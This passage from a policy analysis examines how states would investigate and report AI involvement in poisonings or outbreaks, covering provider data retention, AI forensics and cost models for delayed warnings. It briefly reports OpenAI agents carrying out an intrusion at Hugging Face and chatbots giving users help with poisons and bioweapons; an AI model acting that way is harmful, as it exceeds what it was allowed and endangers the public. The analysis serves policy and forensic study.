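OpenAI, whose agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face, could examine its own records and had a probable answer four days after the intrusion became public. Understanding what the agents had been trying to do took longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its independent account on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack.

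The Medicare case had by far the longest delay, at 84 days. Its two dates do not show how much of that time was spent noticing the access and how much was spent deciding whom to tell. Better monitoring shortens only the time to notice, while a duty to report shortens only the time to decide.

Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay. They probably also understate it, because the table cannot include cases in which nobody discovered the AI use.

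### Records in another country

In Las Vegas, American police were dealing with an American company, but State A's police need records from State B. Such records are usually obtained through a request for mutual legal assistance. Prosecutors in State A write to the authorities in State B, who check the request and, if necessary, ask a court to order the provider to hand over the records.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. If State A asked on day 75 and waited that long, the records would arrive around day 380. Under the two-track timetable, State A's closing statement is due on day 389, so investigators would have about nine days to study the most important evidence in the case.

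Some countries have faster arrangements. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let police in one country send certain orders directly to companies in the other. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Those rules may not cover every chatbot, and they would not help State A if it were outside the EU.

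Investigators may also find evidence outside the provider's records. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that AI systems leave at each stage of their development and use. For example, conversations can remain in a phone's cache, and an advertising company may still hold data about a user after the provider has deleted it. Police can sometimes also use a seized device to reach an account's history on the provider's servers. This can save months, but countries differ on whether it is lawful when the servers are abroad.

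### When the records disappear

Even a fast request fails if the records have gone. The main providers' policies, as published in 2025, differed widely:

- OpenAI removed a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. Most data sent by software developers also stayed for up to 30 days.
- Anthropic used the same 30 days for deleted conversations. It kept conversations for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them as breaking its rules.
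- Google deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months by default. If users had turned their history off, it kept conversations for up to 72 hours.

These periods change. Anthropic, for example, introduced its five-year option only in August 2025. Investigators therefore need the policy that applied when the conversation took place.

Suppose the man in State A deleted his conversations on day 1. Under a 30-day policy, the provider's copy could survive until about day 31. A preservation request on day 24 might be just in time to save it, but one on day 75 would be more than six weeks too late. If the commune in Oregon had consulted a chatbot and deleted the conversations, the provider's copies would have been gone long before the informants came forward.

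Courts can order AI providers to stop deleting records, as a records hold would. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The obligation lasted until late September. The order showed that a large provider can suspend deletion on a very large scale, but it also affected a great many people who had nothing to do with the case.

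Some business accounts have "zero data retention", which means that the provider does not store the content of a request after answering it. Billing and usage records may then be the only evidence the provider has. They could show that the man had used a model heavily in the weeks before the poisoning, but not what he had asked it. That might support a finding of "suspected", but probably not a stronger one.

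If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider would have a record of it, but the computer could still hold the model, its settings and the conversations. Staeves and colleagues argue that AI systems leave traces in the same places as other software, so investigators can usually collect them with existing tools or modest adaptations. If the computer were wiped or missing, investigators would have only indirect evidence, such as a receipt for rented computing power.

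### What the poison itself can reveal

Investigators are unlikely to be able to tell from the germ or poison itself that an AI system designed it. An image generator can watermark a picture or leave its settings in the file, but no comparable mark reliably distinguishes a toxin that a model proposed from one that a scientist designed without it. Laboratory analysis may show that somebody altered a germ, but the idea for the alteration could have come from a model, a published paper or the researcher. If a chatbot only advised someone on using a known poison, there is no AI design for the laboratory to find.

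AI could also make an attack harder to recognise. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in an essay for the US National Defense University, warn that attackers might use AI to design agents that resemble natural variants. Investigators could then never get past the second step to look for a suspect. The essay gives no example of such an agent, so this is a possibility to plan for rather than an established cause of delay. The essay also calls for tools that detect "synthetic signatures", which suggests that investigators cannot yet rely on such tools.

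Investigators will therefore usually have to rely on computer records and on what people did to establish that AI was involved. For example, poison in the blood of the suspect's patients would not be strong evidence of AI involvement by itself, but it would be if it matched a design file on his laptop.

### What investigators can conclude from the records they have

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigator's conclusions depend above all on what he or she can examine. They distinguish three levels of access:

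| Access | What the investigator can examine | Who might have it in State A's case | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model, its training data and its internal records | The provider | A fairly confident account of why the model behaved as it did |
| Grey-box | Logs, instructions and records of the system's actions, but not the model itself | A company that had built its own service on the model | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause |
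| Black-box | Questions, answers and other outward behaviour | State A's police, unless the provider cooperates | A description of the behaviour, with little confidence about its cause |

They illustrate this with an invented AI financial adviser that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can connect the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm using the adviser can rule out some other explanations. An outside regulator can show that the adviser behaves badly but not why, and then discovers that the provider has already updated the model.

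That last problem could easily arise in State A. If police put the man's questions to the chatbot on day 75, they may be testing a different version from the one he used. Even the same version can answer the same question differently each time, so a refusal on day 75 doesn't prove that the chatbot refused him. A saved copy of the original conversation is much better evidence than a repeat of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to keep a verifiable, dated record linking each output to the exact version and settings that produced it, but there is no standard way to do this.

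One proposed framework ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips running a model may last only for a single request. The full text the model received, including hidden instructions and any documents it looked up, may also disappear that quickly unless the provider logs it. Ordinary logs last longer, and the model and its training data last longer still. The provider usually holds this longer-lasting evidence, and the people harmed by an incident seldom have access to it. According to the paper that proposes the framework, nobody has yet evaluated it across a range of real investigations.

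If a poisoner only asked a chatbot for advice, State A mainly needs to know what he asked, what the chatbot answered and what he then did. It may not need to examine the model's inner workings. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can use established methods to study users' conversations and intentions and to list the actions an AI system took.

Connecting those actions to a user's instructions is much harder, and in their view requires methods that do not yet exist. Suppose an AI agent ordered the chemicals for the poison. Police could find the orders and the agent's log but still be unable to show whether the man asked for those chemicals or the agent chose them while following a vaguer instruction. This matters a great deal in a criminal trial, because the link to his instructions makes him responsible for the purchase. So of the four kinds of AI involvement, advice will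 often be the easiest to establish and action by an AI agent the hardest.

Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with conventional evidence, such as policies, test results and records of software changes, and to examine the model itself last. They checked their catalogue against one real case, the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Although investigators knew about the AI system from the start, the US National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to determine how the software, the safety driver and the company had each contributed.

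The crash is a warning about the last of the five steps. To show that the chatbot contributed, State A's investigators would have to compare the dates of its answers with the man's notes, purchases and laboratory work. They would also need a biologist or chemist to check whether the advice was correct and whether the poison he made reflected it. If the chatbot gave him a wrong answer and he succeeded by another method, that answer did not contribute to the poisoning.

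### Three patterns

Sometimes the AI evidence will come first. A provider may notice a dangerous conversation before anyone falls ill, or discover that its own agents caused an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. In a poisoning, State B would then know that the chatbot had helped the man, but not whether he had succeeded. It would need findings from State A's hospitals and laboratories to connect the conversation to any patients. If the two governments were already in touch, that connection could be made within hours of the first diagnosis.

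More often, the evidence will probably come weeks or months later. If police have a suspect and can open his devices, the two bombings suggest that they may discover chatbot use within about three weeks. A locked device or a foreign provider could extend that to a year. Finding a suspect takes additional time, and the three poisonings show that its length is very hard to predict. A deadline counted from the health alert would therefore be unrealistic for a definite finding on AI involvement, although State A could still report by then that it did not know.

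In other cases, nobody will ever settle the question. Investigators may never agree whether an outbreak was natural, may never find the person behind an attack, or may arrest someone whose AI conversations no longer exist. In the ricin plot in India, police had suspects, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Private models and accounts without stored records could make such cases more common, even as the tools for examining AI systems improve. Once the evidence is gone, more time will not help investigators, and they can accurately report only that AI involvement is undetermined.

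## What the delay costs under each design

A late health alert and a late AI finding harm different people. If State A's ministry reports the illness a week late, the delay harms people who catch it that week or reach a doctor too late for treatment. If State A takes twelve weeks to report that a chatbot was involved, its patients are no worse off, but somebody else may have used the same chatbot to plan another poisoning. The two delays should be assessed separately, because a fast AI finding can't make up for a slow alert.

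The formulas below treat the two costs separately. Every input is invented unless the text names a source, so the results can help readers compare the designs but not predict casualties.

### A late alert in a contagious outbreak

Suppose the illness in State A passes from person to person and early cases double every d days. If other people start acting D days later than they could have, the delay multiplies the number of cases by

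2^(D/d)

With a doubling time of three days, waiting 2, 7 or 14 days multiplies the number of cases by about 1.6, 5 or 25. D is the delay in responding to the outbreak, so the formula gives the largest increase in cases that a late alert can cause. If no government would have acted on an earlier alert, the late alert caused no extra cases.

England's first wave of COVID-19 provides a rough check on the formula. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day before social distancing took effect, doubling every 3.6 days. At that rate, the formula implies that acting one week earlier would have cut cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%. The researchers' simulations gave the same percentages. The team also estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about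 34,000 deaths by 1 June 2020 and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

The match is close because the simulations also assume exponential growth, so it confirms the arithmetic without testing that assumption. In a model of the United States that Arnold and colleagues cite, one week had a smaller effect, reducing reported infections by 57%.

An outbreak grows exponentially only while each patient infects about as many others as earlier patients did. Growth slows when people stay at home, when officials isolate patients' contacts, or when most people around a patient have already had the disease. Growth can also be slower than exponential from the start. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* lists Ebola, influenza, smallpox, plague and measles among the diseases for which researchers have seen this. *GrowthPredict*, a guide to forecasting software, explains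 that Ebola spreads through close contact, so it can run out of people to infect among those close to a patient.

Epidemiologists describe slower growth by adding an exponent, here called m, to the usual equation:

new cases per day = g × (total cases so far)^m

Here g sets the speed. If m is 1, growth is exponential, and if m is 0, the same number of people fall ill every day. Both columns of the table start with State A's twelve patients and the same initial speed.

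| Delay | Cases if they double every 3 days (m = 1) | Cases if growth slows (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 19 | 18 |
| 7 days | 60 | 39 |
| 14 days | 305 | 82 |

For a delay of two days, the choice of model hardly matters, but for two weeks the exponential formula gives nearly four times as many cases. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* describes a simple test that plots the cases on a logarithmic scale. A straight line through several generations of infection supports exponential growth, and a line that bends downwards means growth is slower. State A can't use this test on day 3 because twelve patients are too few. Arnold and colleagues started their analysis only once England had more than 100 confirmed cases, since chance distorts small numbers.

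### A late alert after a poison or anthrax release

A poison doesn't spread from one patient to the next like an infection. Neither, in practice, does anthrax. A late alert therefore doesn't multiply the victims of a single release, but it uses up the time in which treatment works:

extra deaths = people exposed × (share saved by prompt treatment − share saved by late treatment)

The delay can't kill more people than were exposed, but deaths can reach that limit quickly. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) models an anthrax cloud over a suburb, with 100,000 people exposed. In its most favourable case, preventive treatment that began on the day of the release avoided losses of $22.4 billion, mostly the future earnings of people who would otherwise have died. Starting on day 3 avoided $8.4 billion, and starting on day 6 avoided only $1.0 billion.

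McBrien, Kleinman and colleagues (2010), in *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks*, simulated anthrax attacks on eastern Massachusetts. Detection on any of the first three days saved about 1,400 lives, and losses rose more steeply after that. These results probably differ from Kaufmann and colleagues' partly because this model assumes that treatment saves six out of seven patients in the early stage of the illness, while theirs assumes that at least half of all patients with symptoms die. A week's delay is too long in both models, but they differ on how much an alert on day 1 gains over one on day 3.

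An early but vague alert also costs money. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that for every exposed person who sought treatment, 5 to 15 unexposed people would too. When they cut the number of people exposed by 90%, treatment programmes that started on day 4 or later cost more than they saved. An alert that gives the place and time of exposure reduces unnecessary treatment, but information about a chatbot would not.

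The useful window for treating nerve agent poisoning is usually hours. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and drugs called oximes can restore it if given soon enough. *Creating realistic nerve agent victim profiles for computer simulation* reports that the traditional advice is to give oximes within one hour of exposure, although later doses still help. *Seizure and Status Epilepticus in Human Organophosphate Poisoning*, a review of the wider family of poisons that includes nerve agents, gives an outer limit of 48 hours and recommends giving atropine, the other main antidote, as soon as possible.

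The time limit for treatment with oximes depends on the poison, because the disabled enzyme eventually changes in a way that oximes can't reverse. *Chemical, Physical, and Toxicological Properties of V-Agents* reports that this change takes 36.5 hours with the nerve agent VX but only about four minutes with soman.

State A's alert reaches WHO on day 4 at the latest, after all of these windows have closed for the first victims. Those victims depend on how soon their own doctors recognise the poison. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* covers one sarin poisoning in which medical staff waited six hours for confirmation and meanwhile treated patients without knowing the cause. An international alert can still help travellers, people handling contaminated goods, and hospitals that might face a second release. But delaying it by another day will usually do less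 harm after a nerve agent attack than in a contagious outbreak.

### A late AI finding

If the same model can help other people make a weapon, some of them may try before anyone warns the provider or other governments. Let r be the number of such attempts per week, and T the number of weeks before the first useful warning. Then

expected attempts before the warning = r × T

At a rate of 0.05 attempts a week, or one every 20 weeks, the expected number of attempts is 0.6 during a 12-week delay and about 0.04 during a five-day delay. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 45% in 12 weeks and 3.5% in five days.

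Nobody has measured r for AI-assisted poisonings. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers a comparison, though it didn't use AI. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, dates six of its attempts with biological or chemical weapons between April 1990 and March 1995, which is about one repeat a year, or 0.02 a week. The cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway 38 weeks later. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* counts 8 dead and about 660 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead in Tokyo, where 6,226 people reported injuries to the police. If police had traced the Matsumoto sarin sooner, they might have prevented the Tokyo attack.

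These were repeat attempts by one group, whereas r would include strangers who happened to use the same chatbot. There is little evidence on such people. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites a research network that has documented at least five lone attackers worldwide who consulted chatbots beforehand. Five cases of various kinds are too few to estimate a rate for poisonings. Many attempts would also fail. According to Olson, nobody reported injuries from any of Aum's four biological attempts, despite the cult's wealth.

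A warning prevents further attempts only if a provider or a government can act on it, and acting is harder with an open-weight model. Acting can also provoke an attacker. Olson writes that Aum attacked the subway after learning that police were planning raids, and that the group hoped to kill as many officers as possible.

Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* accounts for this problem by adding a compliance rate, q, to a formula for the value of forecasts. The rate is the chance that people who receive a warning take protective action. By this formula, if only half of them act, the warning is worth half as much.

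Lost records can cost more than slow investigators, because without them there may never be a warning at all. Suppose there is a chance x that the records disappear before investigators get them, and that otherwise the fault stays in use for 52 weeks. Then

expected attempts = r × [(1 − x) × T + x × 52]

With r at 0.05 and a 12-week investigation, a 40% chance of losing the records raises the number of attempts from 0.6 to 1.4. Cutting that chance to 20% lowers the number to 1.0, and finishing the investigation instantly whenever the records survived would have almost the same effect. This favours a records hold, but it depends on the provider taking 52 weeks to replace the model. If the provider replaced it after 26 weeks, the instant investigation would leave 0.5 attempts and the better record-keeping 0.7.

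### When a notice on suspicion is worth sending

A government that warns others early will sometimes be wrong. Let p be the chance that its suspicion is right, B the harm that the notice averts if it is right, and W the cost of the notice if it is wrong. That cost includes a police raid on an innocent student, lost business for the provider, and the time of officials in several countries. On average, the notice does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

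B / W > (1 − p) / p

At p = 0.3, the harm averted must be more than about 2.3 times the harm caused by a wrong notice. The threshold rises to 9 times at p = 0.1 and 99 times at p = 0.01.

Doctors use the same rule when they are unsure of a diagnosis. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. It compares the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated with the harm of treating a healthy one. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the lowest probability of disease that justifies treatment as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). If the benefit is 2.3 times the harm, that probability is 0.3, as before.

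For conversations that a provider's safety system has flagged, p may be very low. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, while the chatbot received about 2.5 billion requests a day. Mediafax's summary, *WSJ*, adds that people familiar with similar exchanges on several companies' chatbots could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the software. One ChatGPT user had asked how to make ricin and mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the authorities.

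If 1 in 100 such users were dangerous, p would be 0.01 and a notice about every one of them would rarely be justified. A notice is easier to justify for the user who mentioned a victim, because that detail raises p a great deal. Failing to report can also allow harm. In one of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues tested, a user later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly didn't alert anyone. The framework classed the case as "discard" because the chatbot was a possible means of detecting the attack, not a cause of it.

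The harm from a mistake also depends on who hears about it. Suppose a correct notice averts 5 units of harm. If a mistaken notice sent quietly to a few police contacts does 1 unit of harm, sending one reduces expected harm whenever the probability that it is correct is above 17%. If a mistaken accusation at a formal BWC meeting does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 67%. State A could therefore reasonably warn others quietly when AI involvement is "suspected" and wait to make a public accusation until it is at least "probable".

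Repeated mistakes make later warnings less useful. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* counts users' declining trust after false alarms as a separate cost. In the formula for notices, the ratio needed at p = 0.3 doubles to 4.7 if only half the recipients act but a mistake does as much damage as before. McBrien and colleagues found that tolerance for false alarms could change which of seven outbreak detection methods looked best. The method that came first in their main analysis did relatively poorly once they excluded settings that produced more than one false alarm every ten days.

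### Four designs in three scenarios

The scenarios differ mainly in when police read the conversations and in how likely the records are to disappear first:

- **Contagious outbreak:** State A's police read the conversations on day 75, as before. The chance of losing the records is 40%, or 20% with a records hold.
- **Toxic release:** the poisoning is plainly a crime, and police read the conversations on day 19. The chance of losing the records is 10%, or 5% with a hold.
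- **Stopped plot:** police arrest the man before anyone is hurt and have read his conversations by day 3, so there is no risk of losing them.

Two-track reporting and the AI notification duty both produce a warning two days after police read the conversations, and the BWC consultation produces one after 60 days, when a formal meeting opens. The two-day figure for two-track reporting assumes that State A treats a model that is still giving dangerous help as an urgent safety matter and doesn't wait for its next scheduled statement. Each warning stops all further attempts, and r is 0.05. Without one, attempts continue for 52 weeks.

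None of the four designs has to delay the health alert, because none adds a question about AI to it. The harm to health is therefore the same under all four, as long as officials keep the two subjects separate. In the contagious outbreak, a single combined report that waited a week for clearance would lead to 60 cases instead of 12. The table gives the expected number of further attempts before a warning.

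| Design | Contagious outbreak | Toxic release | Stopped plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track reporting | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Two-track reporting with a records hold | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| AI notification duty | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| BWC consultation | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the outbreak and the toxic release, plain two-track reporting and the notification duty give the same result because both wait for the same police work. The records hold gives the best result in both cases. The BWC consultation ranks last because a formal meeting takes time to convene.

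Two-track reporting fails in the stopped plot because nobody falls ill. With no patients there may be no health alert, and without one the second track never opens and no hold goes out. The police could still warn other countries, but the design wouldn't require it. There has been a similar case involving a suspected conventional attack. According to *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that he may have used AI to plan it. If he had been planning to use a poison, Canada's health officials would still have had nothing to report.

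The second track therefore needs another trigger: credible evidence that someone has tried to make or obtain a biological or chemical weapon, whether or not anyone is ill. With that trigger, two-track reporting would do as well as the notification duty in this scenario. But it would still begin with the police, so, unlike the notification duty, it would not cover an earlier warning from a provider.

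### Which inputs change the order

Some of the least certain inputs turn out not to affect the ranking.

| Change to the inputs | Effect on expected attempts | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts occur at 0.02 a week, close to Aum's pace | Every figure falls by 60% | None |
| The provider replaces the model after 26 weeks | Most figures fall, by up to half | None |
| The second track waits for the scheduled statement on day 206 | In the outbreak, two-track rises from 1.4 to 1.9, or from 1.0 to 1.7 with a hold | Both fall behind the BWC consultation |
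| State B answers a private BWC question within ten days | In the outbreak, the consultation falls from 1.6 to 1.4 | It draws nearly level with the notification duty |
| The hold misses the man's conversations | In the outbreak, two-track with a hold rises from 1.0 to 1.4 | The hold loses its lead |
| The second track also opens after an arrest | In the stopped plot, two-track falls from 2.6 to 0.04 | It draws level with the notification duty |

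The rate of attempts multiplies every figure equally, so it changes how much is at stake but not which design is best. The delay in two-track reporting matters more. If State A held back a suspicion until its next scheduled statement, more than four months would pass after it read the conversations. Even a formal meeting in Geneva would be quicker. The rule on urgent safety matters therefore needs to cover suspected AI involvement explicitly.

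Comparing patients with attempts requires an assumption about how often attempts succeed. Suppose State A delayed its health alert for two days to coordinate it with the records hold. In the contagious outbreak, that would mean about seven extra cases. The hold prevents 0.4 attempts, which would be 0.08 attacks if one attempt in five succeeded. The delay would be worth it only if each successful attack injured more than about 85 people. Both sarin attacks in Japan injured more than that, so an immediate alert isn't automatically the better choice. But issuing the hold and the alert at the same time avoids the trade-off.

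The notification duty's advantage in the stopped plot also depends on its notices being right. Police who have read a suspect's messages will often have good grounds for a notice. A government that forwards a conversation flagged by a provider may have only a 30% chance of being right. At those odds, sending a notice is worse than not sending one if a correct notice averts less than 2.3 times the harm that a mistaken one causes.

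## Whether states would report early and follow up truthfully

Any of the three designs can fail if governments don't follow it. State A has to send its health alert promptly, even though other countries may respond by closing their borders. It then has to give an honest account of the chatbot, even if that embarrasses its police. Other governments also have to believe that account.

No study has tested, in a real outbreak or an exercise, whether a question about AI would slow or distort a health alert. The case for leaving the question off the form therefore rests on analogy with research on notification times, the treatment of countries that report early, and police involvement in outbreaks.

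### How quickly states report outbreaks now

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) covers 347 outbreaks worldwide, taken from WHO's bulletin of serious outbreaks. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks that African governments reported between 2017 and 2019. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 events that officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda chose for review.

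| Study | Median time to detection | Median time to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kluberg and colleagues | 20 days | 32 days from the start of the outbreak to public communication |
| Impouma and colleagues | 8 days | 3 days from detection to notifying WHO |
| Bochner and colleagues | 6 days | 0 days from detection to telling a domestic health authority |

Only the African study measures the step that an AI question would affect. It counts from when national authorities learn of an outbreak, whereas the IHR deadline runs from when they finish assessing it, so a median of three days doesn't mean that most governments broke the rule. A quarter of the outbreaks took nine days or more. Between 2017 and 2019 the median time to detection fell from 14 days to 4, but the median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4. Governments that hear of an outbreak sooner may have less information and need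 longer to assess it. If officials spent an extra day clearing an AI question, that would add a third to the typical notification time, but the delay would be easy to miss in figures that vary this much.

Bochner and colleagues also asked what had delayed notifications. Officials named 32 obstacles, of which seven were failures to report and only two were poor coordination between agencies. This is mild evidence against the worry that police and intelligence agencies would delay the form, but most of the events were ordinary outbreaks, which those agencies had little reason to look at. The four events that were animal diseases or chemical poisonings took a median of two days to reach the authorities, and one took 24 days. Four cases are too few to show that poisonings take longer to reach them.

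Some evidence suggests that reluctance to report matters as well as capacity. After the current IHR took effect in 2007, outbreaks were detected sooner, but Kluberg and colleagues found no significant improvement in how soon anyone told the public. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assessed 1,435 events against a target of seven days to detect, one to notify and seven to respond. Half met the target, but none of the events in hotels did. A hotel manager could lose guests by reporting an illness, although hotels would also miss the target if guests went home before they fell ill.

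An outbreak that a government successfully hid would not be in these studies' data. They also provide little evidence about attacks. Kluberg and colleagues excluded bioterrorism and laboratory accidents.

### What happened to South Africa

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa detected the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and quickly shared its genetic data. Other countries stopped travel from the region, some less than a day after South Africa confirmed the variant, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". SAMRC, the country's medical research council, wrote that critics had attacked China in 2002 for withholding information about SARS, while South Africa was now suffering for sharing information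 about Omicron.

The bans did damage, especially to tourism, as *The End of the Beginning* describes. They were also of doubtful use. *Omicron*, an article on the episode, notes that Britain was the first country to impose a ban and lifted it on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there.

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) explains that such episodes could make governments hide outbreaks, because a government deciding whether to report can't hold other states to a promise not to overreact. Some of the cost is also outside any government's control. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS outbreak, partly because travellers themselves decided to stay away.

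WHO officials warned at the time that the Omicron travel bans could deter countries from reporting new variants, according to The Washington Times (2021). That is a reasonable prediction, but South Africa did report the variant, and the episode shows only that it suffered for doing so.

Asking about AI could increase that penalty. If other governments took a tick beside "AI involvement unknown" as a hint of foul play, they might close their borders faster, and a health ministry that expected this might delay its report until it could answer "no". Two-track reporting avoids this extra penalty by leaving the question off the form, but it does not reduce the penalty for the health alert itself, which is the one South Africa faced.

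Rewards might help more. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) points out that a report can also bring medical assistance and vaccines. Similarly, a state that opens the second track could receive something useful in return, such as quick access to a provider's records or the loan of AI specialists.

### When an outbreak becomes a police matter

Katz, Graeden and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping stakeholders and policies in response to deliberate biological events*, placed 56 policies and 52 organisations on the timeline of a hypothetical outbreak that turned out to be an attack. They found that nobody had a mandate to lead the whole response. The first suspicion of deliberate use triggered more policies than any other point in the timeline. Security and health bodies overlapped little, so officials who had rarely worked together would suddenly have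 to agree on what to share.

The same paper warns that criminal investigations can prevent data sharing, keep emergency workers away from a site and change who is in charge. This is the closest support in the research for leaving police questions out of the health alert, but it is expert opinion. The paper did not measure how often these problems happen or how much delay they cause.

Advance planning may reduce the problem. *A New Species of Trouble* (Ahabwe, Benkhalifa and colleagues, 2023) recommends that African governments train joint teams of police and epidemiologists, and decide beforehand who may release which information. It also recommends that health authorities tell WHO, and where appropriate the police organisation INTERPOL, as soon as they suspect an intentional release. That advice is in tension with strictly separating health and security reporting. Under it, State A would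 tell WHO about the seized equipment on day 24.

A country with a practised joint team could probably answer "AI involvement unknown" within the hour. In a country without one, the health ministry and the police might never have had to agree on anything before, so some delay is plausible, though nobody can yet estimate how long it would be.

### Accident reports that come late or never

For the second track, civil aviation, with its 12-month target for final accident reports, offers the best available record of whether states deliver a promised explanation. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, has counted how many reports appear:

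- Of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022, only 96 met the requirements and just 31 led to a published report in less than a year, according to AirlineRatings' *IATA Urges Timely, Thorough & Public Accident Reports*.
- Of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023, 63% had a completed report, according to IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation.

The two counts cover different periods and use different tests, so the higher second figure doesn't prove that states are improving. But the International Civil Aviation Organization has reported a rise in the share of accidents with a final report, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports*.

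If governments treated AI findings as they treated the aviation accidents of 2018 to 2022, about one closing statement in seven would arrive within a year. Reporting on time should be easier in aviation, because its inquiries don't assign blame and every airline wants to know why an aircraft crashed. However, State A can answer "undetermined" in its closing statement, which takes much less work than explaining a crash.

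Some reports are late for lack of money and staff, and IATA wants countries to share resources to address this. Others may be late because states prefer to say little. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, insists in *Publication of Final Reports* (2025) that an interim statement is "never an acceptable substitute" for a final report. Two-track reporting would carry the same risk, because State A could send its interim statement on day 206, promise more, and never send the rest.

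### Sverdlovsk and Wuhan

A government can also meet its deadline with a false report. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It gave the same answer when the United States raised the outbreak under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, and Soviet doctors repeated it to American scientists in 1988. In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

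A 12-month deadline would not have helped, because Moscow would have met it by repeating the story about the meat. The truth came out through evidence the government did not control. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been that day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, as the team reported in *Science* in 1994.

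Missing information has hampered the search for the origins of COVID-19. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. In June 2025 its advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals but did not rule out a laboratory leak. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety at the city's laboratories. The group had not received them. China says it has cooperated fully.

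The world had a health alert within weeks of the first known cases but still had no settled explanation five and a half years later. The experts could not all agree on their report. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed.

These are two of the worst cases on record, so they can't show how often governments mislead each other. In both, suspicion also fell on the reporting state's own laboratories. A lone criminal using a foreign chatbot would reflect less badly on State A's government. State B has a large company to protect, so it is under more of the pressure that distorted the earlier inquiries.

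### Who holds the evidence and who has to report

| | Evidence it holds or can obtain | Reasons to be open | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, where people fell ill | Patients, samples, the suspect and his devices | It needs State B's help, and a foreign company makes a convenient culprit | The police missed him, and a trial is coming |
| State B, where the provider is based | Any warning it has received, and the power to demand the provider's records | The same model may endanger its own people | The finding could harm an important industry and bring demands for compensation |
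| The provider | The conversations, safety flags and model version | It can fix the fault, and its records may clear it | Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation |

State A has incentives to report AI involvement as well as to stay silent about it. A government criticised for failing to stop a poisoning might be glad to report the chatbot's role as "established" when the evidence supports only "suspected". Other states should therefore treat an eager accusation from State A as cautiously as a denial from State B.

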